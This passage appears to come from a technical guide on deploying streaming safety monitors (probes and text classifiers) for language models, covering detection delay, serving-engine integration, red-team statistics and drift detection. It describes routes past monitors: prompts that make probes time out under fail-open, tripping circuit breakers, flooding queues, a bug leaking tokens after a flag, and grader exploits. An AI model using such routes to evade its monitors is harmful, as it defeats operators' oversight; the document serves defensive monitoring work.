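|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 0 | 0 | 2.3 | 1.7 | 4.0 | 6.3 |

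The alarm comes at the sixth token.

CUSUM is quick because its score cannot fall below zero and is usually near zero when the harm begins. The gambler from the section on thresholds has no such floor and loses money throughout a harmless opening. With this probe, 200 harmless tokens would lower the logarithm of the gambler's money to about −99. Harmful tokens then add 0.83 each on average, so it would take about 119 of them to get back to the starting point.

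But each return to zero gives the monitor another chance to raise a false alarm, and if harmless text continued forever, CUSUM would eventually raise one. CUSUM can therefore make false alarms rare, but it can't limit the chance of ever raising one, as the gambler's method can.

### The shortest possible delay

No monitor can have both very rare false alarms and an immediate response. A longer run length requires more evidence before an alarm, and each harmful token supplies only a limited amount. Gary Lorden proved in 1971 that the delay can't be much shorter than the evidence required divided by the average evidence per token:

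*d* ≥ log *γ* / *D*.

*D*, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average amount that a harmful token adds to the log-likelihood ratio. In the example it is 0.83, so a mean run length of 100 tokens requires a delay of at least 4.6/0.83 ≈ 5.5 tokens, and a run length of a million requires at least 16.6. Making false alarms 10,000 times rarer only triples the minimum delay, because that delay is proportional to the logarithm of the run length.

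The bound holds strictly only as the run length becomes very large, and the simple formula assumes that the scores are independent. Under those conditions, CUSUM comes close to the bound if the monitor knows both score distributions. To shorten the delay further, the developer needs scores that better separate harmful from harmless text, and doubling *D* halves the minimum delay.

### How close real detectors come

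*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) applied this theory to hallucinations, which are false or unsupported statements by a model. The test set contained 2,700 responses, and people had marked hallucinated passages in 943 of them. For each token, the detectors received 33 measurements, including the probability the model gave the token and signs of whether the source material supported the text.

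Itkin estimated that these measurements carry about 3.5 units of evidence per token. With a mean run length of 100 tokens, the minimum delay is then log(100)/3.5 ≈ 1.3 tokens. The detectors were much slower:

| Detector | Delay on the onsets it caught | Onsets caught |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | 30.8 tokens | 31% |
| Boosted decision trees | 17.9 tokens | 40% |
| Recurrent network with a simple threshold | 13.4 tokens | 30% |
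| Recurrent network with CUSUM | 11.5 tokens | 24% |

The paper's abstract states that every detector caught under a third of the onsets, but its detailed results show 40% for the decision trees. When Itkin counted each miss as a delay lasting until the end of the response, the average delay rose to between 56 and 66 tokens.

Even these results allow far too many false alarms for most products. The average response was about 126 tokens long, so with a mean run length of 100 tokens, a harmless response would typically set off at least one alarm. An alarm before the onset also counted as a miss, which probably explains part of the low recall. As a rough comparison, if a hallucination began 45 tokens into a 125-token response, a monitor that fired at random once every 100 tokens on average would catch about 35% of onsets, with an average delay of about 35 tokens. The linear classifier may have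 done little better than this random monitor. The recurrent network caught no more onsets but clearly detected them sooner.

Most of the improvement over the linear classifier came from better scores for individual tokens. Replacing the classifier with decision trees, which also score each token separately, shortened the delay by 12.9 tokens. Adding CUSUM to the trees cut another 4.5 tokens. Switching from the trees to the recurrent network cut 1.9, which could be due to chance.

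The network's score captured only 0.78 of the 3.5 units of evidence per token, which would make the minimum delay 5.9 tokens. Making the network more or less confident doesn't help, because this rescales the evidence from harmless and harmful tokens alike. Itkin also compared each response with five other responses to the same request, which added information, but the retrained network was no faster. The 1.3-token bound may be too low, because neighbouring tokens share some of their evidence.

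Itkin studied false statements and didn't test whether the results carry over to harmful instructions, so it is safer to reuse the method than to assume the same numbers. Harmful instructions may well be easier to detect quickly, because instructions for making a nerve agent use distinctive words, whereas a false date can look exactly like a true one.

### Measured delays on harmful text

Zibakhsh, Aghazadeh and Koushanfar (2026), in *Run One, Get Two*, measured the delay of three monitors on the 813 harmful responses from the Qwen team's timing test. The first was the smallest version of Qwen3Guard-Stream, a separate text classifier. The second was SingProbe, a probe that Ant Group describes in *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026). The third was their own monitor, ToRA, which runs a slightly modified copy of the model's upper layers alongside the originals. The GPU reads the shared weights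 once for both, so ToRA adds little time.

They set the thresholds to flag at most 5% or 1% of safe responses in their validation data:

| Monitor | Caught, 5% limit | Median delay | Caught, 1% limit | Median delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Stream | 84.7% | 7 tokens | 61.0% | 17 tokens |
| SingProbe | 71.8% | 7 tokens | 48.5% | 12 tokens |
| ToRA | 83.6% | 5 tokens | 59.5% | 8.3 tokens |

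Reducing false alarms made every monitor slower and lowered its recall by about 24 percentage points. A production limit of 0.05% would probably lower recall further and lengthen the delay.

With the 1% limit, SingProbe looks faster than the Qwen monitor, but it caught fewer than half of the 813 harmful responses, so the median response got no alarm. A delay is hard to interpret without the recall, as with the averages in the section on thresholds.

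A developer could combine the two by reporting the share of all harmful responses that the monitor flags within a set number of tokens after the harm begins. If the software holds back 25 tokens, for example, the useful limit is 25 minus any tokens lost to computing and stopping.

The monitors also slowed the model by different amounts. With one user on one GPU, the model generated 336 tokens per second without a monitor, 331 with SingProbe, 325 with ToRA and 181 with the Qwen monitor. Zibakhsh and colleagues warn that ToRA's advantage may shrink when a server handles many users at once, because the GPU then has less spare computing capacity. They tested ToRA's accuracy only on a model with 0.6 billion parameters.

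The delays are approximate because the test marks only which sentence is the first unsafe one. *Predict, Don't React* notes that such sentences typically open with neutral words, so some of the five to seven tokens may have come before the harm.

### Alarms that come too early

A monitor that reacts to the prompt can raise an alarm before the harmful text appears. *HaloGuard 2.0* tests an early version of its monitor on 332 prompts, each with one response that turns harmful partway through and one that stays safe. On the harmful responses, the median first alarm came 40 tokens before the harmful text began.

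The developers concluded that the monitor was responding mainly to the prompt, which both responses in a pair shared, rather than anticipating harm. It flagged both responses in 46% of the pairs, neither in 40%, and only the harmful one in 14%. It never flagged only the safe one. In its training data, only 2.2% of the harmful responses had any safe text before the harm, so training did little to teach it where harm begins.

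*SingProbe Technical Report* observes that most harmful responses in existing safety datasets turn harmful near the start, so it introduces a test with longer safe openings. In this test, some responses give background or a disclaimer before the harmful part, and others answer several harmless questions before a harmful one. The test also includes safe refusals of harmful requests and safe continuations of the same openings.

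The report also compares the two probe-training losses described earlier, Kelp's loss and the weighted loss from *Constitutional Classifiers++*, using the same model and training data. Averaged over three tests, Kelp's loss was slightly better at identifying harmful responses (AUROC of 0.991 against 0.988), while the weighted loss was better at identifying harmful tokens (0.948 against 0.919). The weighted loss is therefore probably the better choice for an operator who wants to stop responses at the right point.

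### Training a monitor to react sooner

Labels that mark where harm begins can shorten the delay. Zibakhsh and colleagues used the Qwen monitor to find the onset in each harmful training response, then labelled 128 positions per response as before or after it. In a single trial without these onsets, ToRA's median delay was 25 tokens instead of 5. It caught 85.0% of harmful responses with the 5% limit, about the same as with them, so a developer who measured only recall would have missed the labels' benefit.

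A monitor can also estimate for itself where harmful text begins. Wei and colleagues start by labelling every token of a harmful response as harmful. After each round of training, they move the labels towards the points where the monitor's score rose. On one test set, this cut false alarms from 137 to 38 but raised misses from 10 to 31. They didn't measure the delay in tokens.

*HaloGuard 2.0* trained a copy of its monitor on matched pairs of responses, with about half of the harmful ones opening safely. This taught the copy to read the response but made it less accurate on standard tests, so the released monitor has weights halfway between the original's and the copy's. In an earlier round of the same work, the copy caught 72.6% of cases in which harm began mid-response and had an average F1 score of 76.3% on standard tests. The halfway version caught 47.6% and had an average F1 score of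 81.0%. The paper suggests that an operator who cares most about stopping harm early may prefer a version closer to the copy.

The alarm rule can also shorten the delay by a few tokens. Li and colleagues wait for a fixed number of harmful tokens, whereas *HaloGuard 2.0* raises an alarm after one token with a score of at least 97.5%, or after two in a row with scores of at least 70%. Like CUSUM, this rule stops a response immediately when the evidence is strong and requires more evidence when it is weaker.

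## Running the monitor inside the serving system

A linear probe adds less than a thousandth of a percent to a large model's arithmetic, but installing it carelessly can double the time the model takes per token. In *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference*, Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) timed a 1.7-billion-parameter model while reading its activations. Ordinary hooks, which are Python code that runs whenever the model reaches a chosen layer, made each decoding step 117% longer, while their own software made it 5% longer. Neither test ran a probe, so all the extra time came from collecting activations.

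Hooks are slow partly because they run on the CPU while the model runs on the GPU. A serving engine normally keeps the two from waiting for each other. Gordic explains that vLLM records the model's sequence of GPU operations in advance, as a CUDA graph, and replays it at each step. Python hooks don't run during a replay, so a developer who relies on them has to turn replay off, which slows the model itself. The developer can instead write the probe as GPU operations and include it in the recording.

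Moving activations to the CPU takes time too. Schmitt-Ulms, in *Extracting hidden states from vLLM*, calculates that the activations from four layers of Qwen3-8B take up 268 megabytes for a sequence of about 8,000 tokens. If the probe runs on the GPU, the software only has to move one four-byte score per token, or about 32 kilobytes in total.

The feature that Schmitt-Ulms describes comes with vLLM, but it is better suited to collecting training data than to live monitoring. It saves activations only for prompt tokens, and its first version blocked the engine while writing them to disk. ProjectDMX's *DMI vs. vLLM Hidden State Extraction*, a benchmark from the developers of Yu and colleagues' rival software, found that the vLLM feature reduced prompt processing speed by 20% to 42%.

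### Matching each row to its request

When vLLM runs a layer, the activations for the whole batch form one table, with a row for each token in the current step. A request that is decoding usually contributes one row, and a request in prefill contributes many. The engine may also split a long prompt across several steps. According to vLLM's *Logits Processors*, the engine can add, remove and reorder requests at the start of every step, so the same row can belong to a different user's request each time.

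Suppose Ana and Carla are receiving responses while the engine reads Ben's six-token prompt in two pieces. Ana's response ends after the first step.

| Row | First step | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana, token 15 | Ben, token 5 |
| 2 | Ben, token 1 | Ben, token 6 |
| 3 | Ben, token 2 | Carla, token 32 |
| 4 | Ben, token 3 | |
| 5 | Ben, token 4 | |
| 6 | Carla, token 31 | |

If the monitor kept using the first step's layout, it would treat row 3 as Ben's. An alarm about Carla's response would then stop Ben's instead of Carla's.

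*Undercurrent*, the open-source tool for running probes in live engines, works out the correct layout at every step from the engine's schedule. Its publisher is a company, Wrynx. For each request *j*, the schedule gives the number of tokens in this step, *n*ⱼ, and the number the engine has already processed, *c*ⱼ. The request's *i*-th token in this step is then in row

*n*₁ + … + *n*ⱼ₋₁ + *i*,

and its position in the conversation is *c*ⱼ + *i*. In the second step, Ben has two tokens and Carla has one, after 31 earlier ones, so Carla's token is in row 2 + 1 = 3 at position 31 + 1 = 32. A position beyond the end of the prompt belongs to the response. The software does this once per step and uses the result for every layer. If it finds a request it doesn't recognise, it raises an error.

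A probe that keeps state, such as a moving average, also has to find the right state for each row. *PGuard* (2026) describes a family of probes from Alibaba that store this state in GPU memory. Each request has its own slot, which it keeps until it ends, even if its row changes.

Even when the monitor finds the right row, it can read the wrong numbers. In vLLM's version of the Llama models, each layer returns two sets of numbers, and a probe trained on the residual stream (the running total that each layer adds to) needs their sum. A simple hook would take only the first set. *Undercurrent* adds the two sets and includes a test that compares the sum with activations from the same model running in Hugging Face's software. The test requires agreement to within 0.1%, whereas using only the first set would produce errors about as large as the activations themselves.

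### Inline and asynchronous probes

*Undercurrent* can run a probe inline, where the model waits for the probe to finish, or asynchronously, where the probe takes activations from a queue while the model keeps running.

If an inline probe reads *m* lists of activations per step, and each list takes *c* seconds to copy and *p* seconds to score, the step becomes longer by about

*m* × (*c* + *p*).

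With several probes, the developer adds up their delays. In the formula, a probe's delay doesn't depend on model size, so the same probe slows a fast model by a larger percentage than a slow one.

*Undercurrent* (Alizishaan Khatri) measured probe times on a laptop processor with GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. A small neural probe took about 0.16 milliseconds per list of activations. Eight of them took 1.28 milliseconds per token, or about 2.7% of a 47-millisecond step. The effect on overall speed was too small to detect. Speed varied by about 5% between runs without probes, and every version with probes came within 7% of the average.

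Khatri gives no GPU measurements and warns that inline probes would take up a larger share of each step on a GPU, because GPU steps are much shorter. The system would also have to copy the activations from the GPU to the CPU, where these probes run.

The monitor's work also grows with the number of users. With 64 people using the model at once, the eight probes would have to read 512 lists per step. At the laptop's speed, scoring them one at a time would take 82 milliseconds, about four times as long as a whole step at 50 tokens per second. A GPU can avoid this delay by scoring all the lists together in one matrix multiplication. *Undercurrent* leaves GPU probes to future work.

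### What probes cost on GPUs

Alibaba's probes run on the GPU inside SGLang, another serving engine. *PGuard* reports that the probes reduced tokens produced per second by at most 2.9% in tests with eight requests at a time on models with 9 billion to 122 billion parameters.

Before optimisation, the loss was between 2.4% and 5.3%. For a probe with a recurrent memory, the largest saving came from sending scores to the CPU in the background, so that the GPU didn't have to wait. On the smallest model, this reduced the loss from 2.9% to 1.2%. The developers also saved time by updating the probe's memory at every token but calculating a score only at intervals. Calculating a score every ten tokens delays an alarm by at most nine tokens.

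These percentages are rough. The paper gives two sets of results for the recurrent probe with 4,096-token prompts, apparently from the same setup. The losses were 0.9% to 1.1% in one set and 1.5% to 2.0% in the other. In one result for a different probe, the monitored model ran 0.9% faster than the unmonitored one.

Spanioli and David (2026) tested a much heavier load in *GateWatch*, running 1,000 probes at once in vLLM to monitor Gemma 2 9B on a single GPU. The table also shows how much less memory was left for caching each conversation's intermediate results.

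| 1,000 probes of each kind | Output lost | Cache space lost |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, one layer, last token only | 1.5% | 0.1% |
| Linear, all 42 layers, storing activations first | 14.9% | 23.5% |
| Linear, all 42 layers, scoring as each layer runs | 4.2% | 0.7% |
| Logical rules, all 42 layers | 2.9% | 0.2% |

The second and third rows use the same probes. In the second, the software stores every layer's activations and applies the probes at the end of the pass. In the third, it adds each layer's contribution to a running score and then discards that layer's activations. Stored activations leave less memory for the cache, which can reduce the number of conversations a busy server handles at once, even when the probes require very little arithmetic.

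Spanioli and David designed the logical rules themselves. Each rule checks whether a few features of the activations meet a condition such as "A or B, but not C". All but 48 of the thousand rules were artificial, and the linear probes that read all 42 layers had random weights, because the test measured only their overhead.

Operators are unlikely to need a thousand probes, but if running that many linear probes on one layer reduces output by 1.5%, a developer who wants ten can choose them for accuracy rather than for low overhead.

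Occasional long waits may also not show up in the average speed. At eight requests per second, the logical rules raised the 99th-percentile time per token by 5.5%, while small neural probes that read all the layers raised it by 23.7%.

Alfano and colleagues' probe for Beam reduced output by 4.8% on shared GPUs, so an operator should probably expect a well-built probe to lower it by a few per cent.

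### When a probe is slow or fails

An inline probe can hang or crash while the model waits for it, so *Undercurrent* lets the developer set a time limit for each probe. If a probe does not finish in time, the software either lets the response continue (failing open) or stops it (failing closed).

Suppose a probe fails at random on one response in 10,000, and one response in 10,000 is harmful. Failing closed would stop about 100 harmless responses per million, while failing open would let through an unchecked harmful response only about once in 100 million. Failing open therefore looks much better, but only if the failures are random. If an attacker finds a prompt that makes the probe time out, failing open lets that prompt through every time.

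*Undercurrent* recommends failing open for quality monitors and failing closed for safety checks where unchecked text would be worse than a response that ends early. An operator with a second monitor can take the milder step of holding the user's text and sending the exchange to the text classifier.

Waiting for a probe can delay every request in a shared batch, even with a short time limit. All the requests go through the layers together, so the GPU can't run layer 17 for 63 users while the 64th waits for a probe at layer 16. If the limit is 250 milliseconds, one slow probe can delay all 64 users by that long, which is about 12 tokens each at 50 tokens per second. It is usually better to hold back one user's text than to pause the model. The engine keeps generating for everyone, and the software waits for the probe's result before it displays that user's next words.

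A probe that has broken down completely would repeatedly use up its whole time limit. A circuit breaker prevents this by counting consecutive failures and changing how the software treats the probe once the count reaches a threshold. *Undercurrent* sets the threshold at five by default and counts across all requests, resetting to zero after any success. A single attacker could trip the breaker on a quiet service with five bad requests in a row, but would have trouble on a busy one, where other people's successful checks would keep resetting the count.

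After the fifth failure, *Undercurrent* issues a warning and returns the probe to its default mode, in which the software waits as long as the probe takes. This seems risky, because a hung probe could hold up the whole batch indefinitely. A circuit breaker more commonly stops calling the faulty component for a while and then tries it again. For a safety monitor, the operator also needs substitute coverage during that time, for example by sending more traffic to the text classifier.

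### What a full queue should drop

An asynchronous probe that is slower than the model will eventually fill its queue. The software can then discard the oldest activations, discard the newest, or make the model wait. Khatri tested all three with a probe that took 100 milliseconds per token, about twice as long as the model, and a queue with four places.

| When the queue is full | Activations the probe read | Tokens per second |
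|---|---|---|
| Drop the oldest | 479 of 1,008 | 20.6 |
| Drop the newest | 503 of 1,008 | 19.7 |
| Make the model wait | 1,008 of 1,008 | 9.9 |

Without a probe, the model produced 21.3 tokens per second. Dropping activations kept it near that speed but lost about half the data, while keeping them all cut the speed by more than half.

For a monitor that has to stop a response, dropping the oldest activations is usually better because the probe then reads more recent text. In Khatri's test, the four places would hold activations from the latest four tokens, so each would wait at most about 0.2 seconds before the probe read it. If the software dropped the newest instead, each activation it accepted would wait about 0.4 seconds for those ahead of it. With *Undercurrent*'s default of 32 places, the waits would be about 1.5 and 3.2 seconds, respectively. A longer queue helps with short bursts,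 but it only delays the alarms if the probe is always too slow.

Lost activations also delay the alarm from a monitor that averages its scores. If the probe must read seven harmful tokens before the average reaches the threshold, but it reads only every other token, the alarm comes after about fourteen.

A monitor for an exact rule shouldn't drop any events, because one missing event, such as a customer's withdrawal of consent, can change every later verdict. Tool calls are rare enough that the agent can usually wait for the monitor to catch up.

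Yu and colleagues' software can leave whole requests out of its records, newest first, instead of dropping single activations. This gives researchers complete records of the rest, and in an extreme overload it reduced the added running time from 692% to 56%. Skipping the newest requests would be a poor choice for a misuse monitor, since an attacker could flood the service and then send a harmful request that goes unchecked.

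### Why an abort takes effect late

The model computes a token's activations in the same pass that it uses to choose the next token, so by the time a probe has scored token 100, the model has usually produced token 101. In one of Khatri's tests, an inline probe flagged an insulting prompt before the response began, but the model still produced one token, a line break.

In vLLM, a request that the probe cancels during one step still takes part in the next, because the engine plans a whole step before it checks for cancelled requests. *Undercurrent* gives the extra delay as at least one token, and a few under heavy load. If the engine runs in a separate process from the monitor, the software has to collect the activations after each step, which can add another step of delay.

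Other engines have similar delays because they prepare work in advance. NVIDIA's *Overlap Scheduler* describes software that starts the next step on the GPU while the CPU processes the results of the last one. This overlap is on by default. It adds one decoding step but greatly increases throughput. AWS also schedules one step ahead when vLLM runs on its Trainium chips.

When the monitor raises an alarm, the software should first stop displaying text to protect the user, then tell the engine to cancel the request to save computation. Any tokens the engine generates before the cancellation takes effect do no harm if the user never sees them.

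### A recommended arrangement

A service that streams its responses can sensibly run the probe inline and the text classifier in parallel with the stream, holding back enough text to cover the classifier's delay.

The probe should run on the GPU as part of the model's recorded operations and score all the rows together. The software sends the scores to the CPU in the background and displays each token only after its score arrives. If a score passes the escalation threshold, the text classifier checks the exchange on a separate GPU while the model keeps generating text.

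Suppose the model writes 50 tokens per second and the software holds back the latest 25. The response turns harmful at token 193, and the probe escalates it to the classifier at token 200. The classifier takes 0.3 seconds. By then the model has reached token 215, and the user has seen the text up to token 190. If the classifier clears the response, the user never notices the check. If it confirms the alarm, the software discards everything after token 190 and cancels the request.

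If the verdict takes longer than 0.3 seconds, the software should pause the display until it arrives. Such delays are most likely with long prompts, because the classifier has to process the prompt before it can evaluate the response.

If an operator wants the classifier to read every response from the start, the classifier has to keep up with the model. Otherwise, according to *Predict, Don't React*, text held for the classifier reaches the user at roughly the classifier's speed. Large models make this easier because they generate text more slowly, which gives the classifier more time to judge each token. The 70-billion-parameter Llama model in that study took 99 milliseconds per token, about ten times as long as the 8-billion-parameter one.

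The evidence for each part of the arrangement varies:

| Part | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Inline probe on the GPU | Measured in two serving engines, with losses of a few per cent |
| Text classifier beside the stream | Measured time per check, but a simulated total delay in *SentGuard* |
| Buffer that covers the classifier's delay | Arithmetic that assumes steady speeds |
| Rules for a full queue | Measured on a laptop, with one request at a time |
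| Time limits and circuit breakers | A design without published timings in *Undercurrent* |

None of these studies tested the whole arrangement. The simulation in *SentGuard* also uses the average time of 36 milliseconds for every check, but a busy classifier will sometimes take much longer. An operator should therefore size the buffer for the slowest checks at peak load, for example by using the 99th-percentile check time.

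## Testing the monitor and keeping it accurate after launch

During the bounty programme for Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers, one report seemed to show an attack that worked on every question. Sharma and colleagues traced it to a bug in the serving software, which let testers receive up to 128 more tokens after the response classifier had flagged the output. Because the classifier itself had worked, testing it alone would not have revealed the bug. Tests should therefore cover the whole system, including the code that stops the response.

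It makes sense to start with the tests that use the fewest resources. Testing on held-out data comes first, because a failure there wastes only computing time. A shadow deployment then measures the monitor on live traffic without affecting users, and expert attackers look for weaknesses that neither test can reveal. After launch, the developer has to keep testing because the model, its users and their requests all change.

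### Held-out data that differ from the training data

If a developer shuffles one collection of prompts and sets a fifth aside, the test prompts will closely resemble the training prompts. The monitor may then score well and still fail on anything unfamiliar. Kramár and colleagues therefore kept some kinds of prompt out of training altogether:

| Kind of prompt | Training | Setting the threshold | Final test |
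|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Short attacks | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Harmless security questions | Yes | No | Yes |
| Attacks over several turns | Yes | No | Yes |
| Long prompts, harmless and harmful | No | No | Yes |
| Known jailbreaks | No | No | Yes |
| Attacks rewritten by another model | No | No | Yes |

No prompt appeared in more than one column. The ordinary prompts for training came from one Google product, and the other ordinary prompts came from a different one. The threshold set contained no coding prompts and the test set contained only coding prompts, so a threshold that suited only chat would have caused false alarms in the test.

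Developers can also separate attacks by who wrote them. People who attack models tend to reuse their own methods, so splitting one person's attempts between training and testing puts near copies in both sets. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues tested their probes only on attempts by people whose work was not in the training data. Sharma and colleagues separated attacks by technique and tested on 5,681 attempts that used methods absent from the automatic variations in their training data.

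To set thresholds, the Gemini researchers minimised a weighted average of error rates. False alarms on ordinary traffic had a weight of 50, misses had a weight of 5, and false alarms on harmless requests that resemble attacks had a weight of 2. The threshold set contained no such look-alikes, so their weight affected only the final test score. If *f* is the false-alarm rate on ordinary prompts and *m* is the miss rate, the threshold therefore minimises

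(50*f* + 5*m*) / 55.

Here is how three possible thresholds for an imaginary monitor would compare:

| Threshold | False alarms | Misses | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.2% | 14% | 1.45% |
| Medium | 0.7% | 8% | 1.36% |
| Low | 2% | 4% | 2.18% |

The medium threshold wins narrowly. These weights seem to treat a false alarm as ten times worse than a miss, but they apply to rates, and harmless prompts vastly outnumber harmful ones. Suppose a share *π* of prompts is harmful and one miss does as much damage as *c* false alarms. The average damage per prompt is then (1 − *π*)*f* + *cπm*, and this matches the 10-to-1 weighting when

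*c* = (1 − *π*) / (10*π*).

If one prompt in 10,000 is harmful, *c* is about 1,000, so one miss counts as much as a thousand false alarms. A developer should do this calculation before reusing another team's weights.

Every method in the study missed some jailbreaks, even though all the jailbreaks came from public sources. Kramár and colleagues report that the lowest miss rate was above 1%, but their detailed results include one probe at 0.8%. That probe flagged 44% of long harmless prompts, which would make it useless in practice. The selected probe missed 2.4%, which would let through about one attempt in 40, though some of these misses may be labelling errors.

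### Shadow deployment on live traffic

In a shadow deployment, the monitor reads live traffic and records its verdicts, but the software doesn't act on them. Anthropic ran a trial this way on Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. The operator learns how often the monitor fires and how it performs at peak traffic, and reviewers can check how many alarms were correct. Recall is much harder to measure, because nobody knows which of the unflagged responses were harmful.

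Measuring a low flag rate takes a lot of traffic. To estimate a rate of 0.05% to within a tenth of its value, with 95% confidence, the operator needs about 380 flags, which takes roughly 770,000 queries. A sample of 5,000 would contain only two or three flags.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues report production refusal rates for four successive systems:

| System | Guarded model | Queries refused |
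|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and response classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two text classifiers | Claude Opus 4 | 0.036% |
| Cascade of a probe and a text classifier | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.050% |

The first three figures come from the first week after each system's deployment, and the last comes from the shadow trial. A shadow trial can't capture how people react to a refusal. Some users will rephrase their request and get refused again, so the live rate could be higher.

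The 0.073% and the 0.38 percentage points reported earlier for the first generation come from different versions of the system with different thresholds, though both versions used separate classifiers for prompts and responses. Sharma and colleagues built the first version to detect chemical weapons content and allowed up to 0.5 percentage points of extra false alarms on multi-turn conversations from WildChat. The later version also covered biological, nuclear and radiological weapons, but its thresholds allowed a refusal rate of only 0.1% on WildChat.

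The two figures also use different units, since the 0.38 points came from a sample of conversations and the 0.073% is a share of queries. If each conversation contained five queries and refusals were independent, 0.073% of queries would mean about 0.36% of conversations. The published figures don't show how much of the gap comes from the thresholds rather than the units. Chance is unlikely to explain it, because a rate of 0.073% would produce about four refusals in a sample of 5,000, and the researchers found about nineteen extra ones.

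Anthropic describes the newest system's 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop, but this compares it with the 0.38 figure. Compared with 0.073%, the drop is 32%. The newest system refused more queries than the two before it, about 140 more per million than the cascade of text classifiers. Its clearest advantage over that cascade is using about an eighth of the compute.

### What the red-team counts can show

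In red-teaming, people try to defeat the system. Anthropic paid outside testers to extract answers to eight questions about weapons. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues counted a vulnerability as serious if one attack extracted answers to more than five of the eight questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Serious vulnerabilities | Queries | Per million queries | 95% interval |
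|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and response classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 10.0 to 32.0 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 1.1 to 32.0 |
| Cascade of two text classifiers | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 2.9 to 20.5 |
| Cascade of a probe and a text classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.1 to 28.1 |

The intervals in the last column are not in the paper. They assume that testers find vulnerabilities independently and at a constant rate, so that the count follows a Poisson distribution. If the expected count is *μ*, the probability of finding exactly *k* is

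*μ*ᵏ e^(−*μ*) / *k*!.

The upper limit is the rate at which testers would find as few vulnerabilities as they did, or fewer, only 2.5% of the time. For the newest system, the probability of finding none or one is e^(−*μ*)(1 + *μ*), where *μ* is the expected number found. This probability equals 2.5% when *μ* is 5.57, and dividing 5.57 by 198,000 queries gives 28 vulnerabilities per million queries.

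A rate of 12 per million falls inside all four intervals, so the counts alone don't show that any system is better than another.

Two systems can differ even when their intervals overlap, so it is worth comparing the oldest and newest systems directly. Testers found 14 vulnerabilities in the two combined, and the newest received 22% of the queries. If both were equally easy to break, the newest would account for one or none of the 14 about 15% of the time, which is too often to rule out luck.

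The evidence is somewhat better for exchange classifiers, which all three later systems use. Together, those systems had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries. If the oldest system were no weaker than the later three, it would account for 13 or more of the 21 total vulnerabilities only about 4% of the time. But this grouping was chosen after the results were known, which weakens the evidence.

Ranking the later systems would require much larger tests. If the true rates for the two cascades are the ones in the table, each system would need about 8 million queries, roughly 40 times as many as the newest one received, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

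The conditions also changed between tests. For both cascades, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, raised the top reward to $35,000 and gave testers sample questions with marking schemes. Attempts by the same person also aren't independent, since someone who finds a weakness will usually keep exploring it. The intervals are therefore probably too narrow.

Discovery times don't settle the ranking, because the paper reports something different for each system:

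- For the oldest system, four attacks answered all eight questions and took 27 hours each on average.
- For the exchange classifier, one attack answered all eight and took 100 hours.
- For the cascade of text classifiers, the five serious vulnerabilities took 33 hours on average.
- For the newest system, the only serious vulnerability took 30 hours.

Testers reported these times themselves. The paper notes that 30 hours is the longest time to a first discovery for any of the four systems, but a system with only one discovery has an advantage on this measure. For example, if discoveries took 30 hours on average and the times were exponentially distributed, the quickest of 13 would take about 2.3 hours.

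Test results also depend on who attacks the monitor. No bounty participant got a model guarded by the cascade of text classifiers to answer all eight questions in as much detail as an unguarded model would. Experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for the guarded model, though they needed automated tools and a great deal of effort. A developer should therefore hire the most capable attackers available and give them time, especially if the first group finds nothing.

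The automatic grader needs testing too. Sharma and colleagues found that the highest-scoring reports mostly exploited weaknesses in the grader instead of defeating the classifiers.

A count of vulnerabilities also doesn't show how dangerous each one is. Anthropic has drafted a severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks, from 0 to 4. The score depends on how much capability the attacker gains, how many kinds of task the jailbreak works on, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it.

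### What makes a monitor less accurate

A monitor can become less accurate even if nobody changes it. A new version of the guarded model may produce different activations, which can make a probe's scores unreliable. Its responses may also differ from those a text classifier was trained on.

New kinds of traffic can raise the false-alarm rate. In the earlier example, chemistry coursework made up 1% of harmless traffic and 5% of it set off an alarm, so the overall rate was 0.05%. If a contract with universities raises coursework's share of harmless traffic to 3%, the overall rate triples to 0.15%, even though the monitor still gives each response the same score.

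Users adapt as well. Attackers share methods that work, and harmless users learn which words to avoid. Xie adds that the model's refusal policy can change after launch.

### Detecting drift across many conversations

Xie proposes reducing each conversation to a score and raising an alarm when the scores depart from their usual pattern for long enough. The CUSUM rule from the section on delay can detect such a departure if it is given one score per conversation instead of one per token.

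Suppose a probe normally escalates 5.5% of conversations, and the operator wants to detect a rise to 6.5%. Each escalation adds log(6.5/5.5) ≈ 0.167 to the running total, and each conversation without one subtracts log(94.5/93.5) ≈ 0.011. As before, the total can't fall below zero. A threshold of log(100,000,000) ≈ 18.4 keeps false alarms to at most one per 100 million conversations on average, or one every 100 days for a service with a million conversations a day.

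After the change, each conversation adds about 0.00091 on average, so the alarm takes about

18.4 / 0.00091 ≈ 20,000 conversations.

The same calculation gives the delay for changes in the final flag rate:

| Change | Conversations before the alarm | Time at a million a day |
|---|---|---|
| Escalations rise from 5.5% to 6.5% | 20,000 | Half an hour |
| Flags rise from 0.05% to 0.1% | 95,000 | 2.3 hours |
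| Flags fall from 0.05% to 0.025% | 240,000 | 5.8 hours |

A change shows up sooner in the escalation rate than in the flag rate because escalations are much more common. Real traffic varies between night and day and between term time and holidays, which would make detection slower or less reliable. The operator can reduce this problem by comparing each hour with the same hour in previous weeks.

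The flag rate alone doesn't show why it changed. In the earlier example with a million responses, the monitor raised 95 correct alarms and about 500 false ones. The total would fall by about 16% whether all the attackers found a way past the monitor or all of them left.

To tell these apart, the operator can replay a fixed set of known attacks through the live system every day. If the monitor caught 950 of 1,000 last week and catches only 900 today, a change in traffic can't be the reason, because the prompts are the same. A steady result doesn't rule out new attacks, so the operator still needs regular red-teaming and a way for outsiders to report jailbreaks. Anthropic runs such a programme for Claude Fable 5, a model it launched in June 2026.

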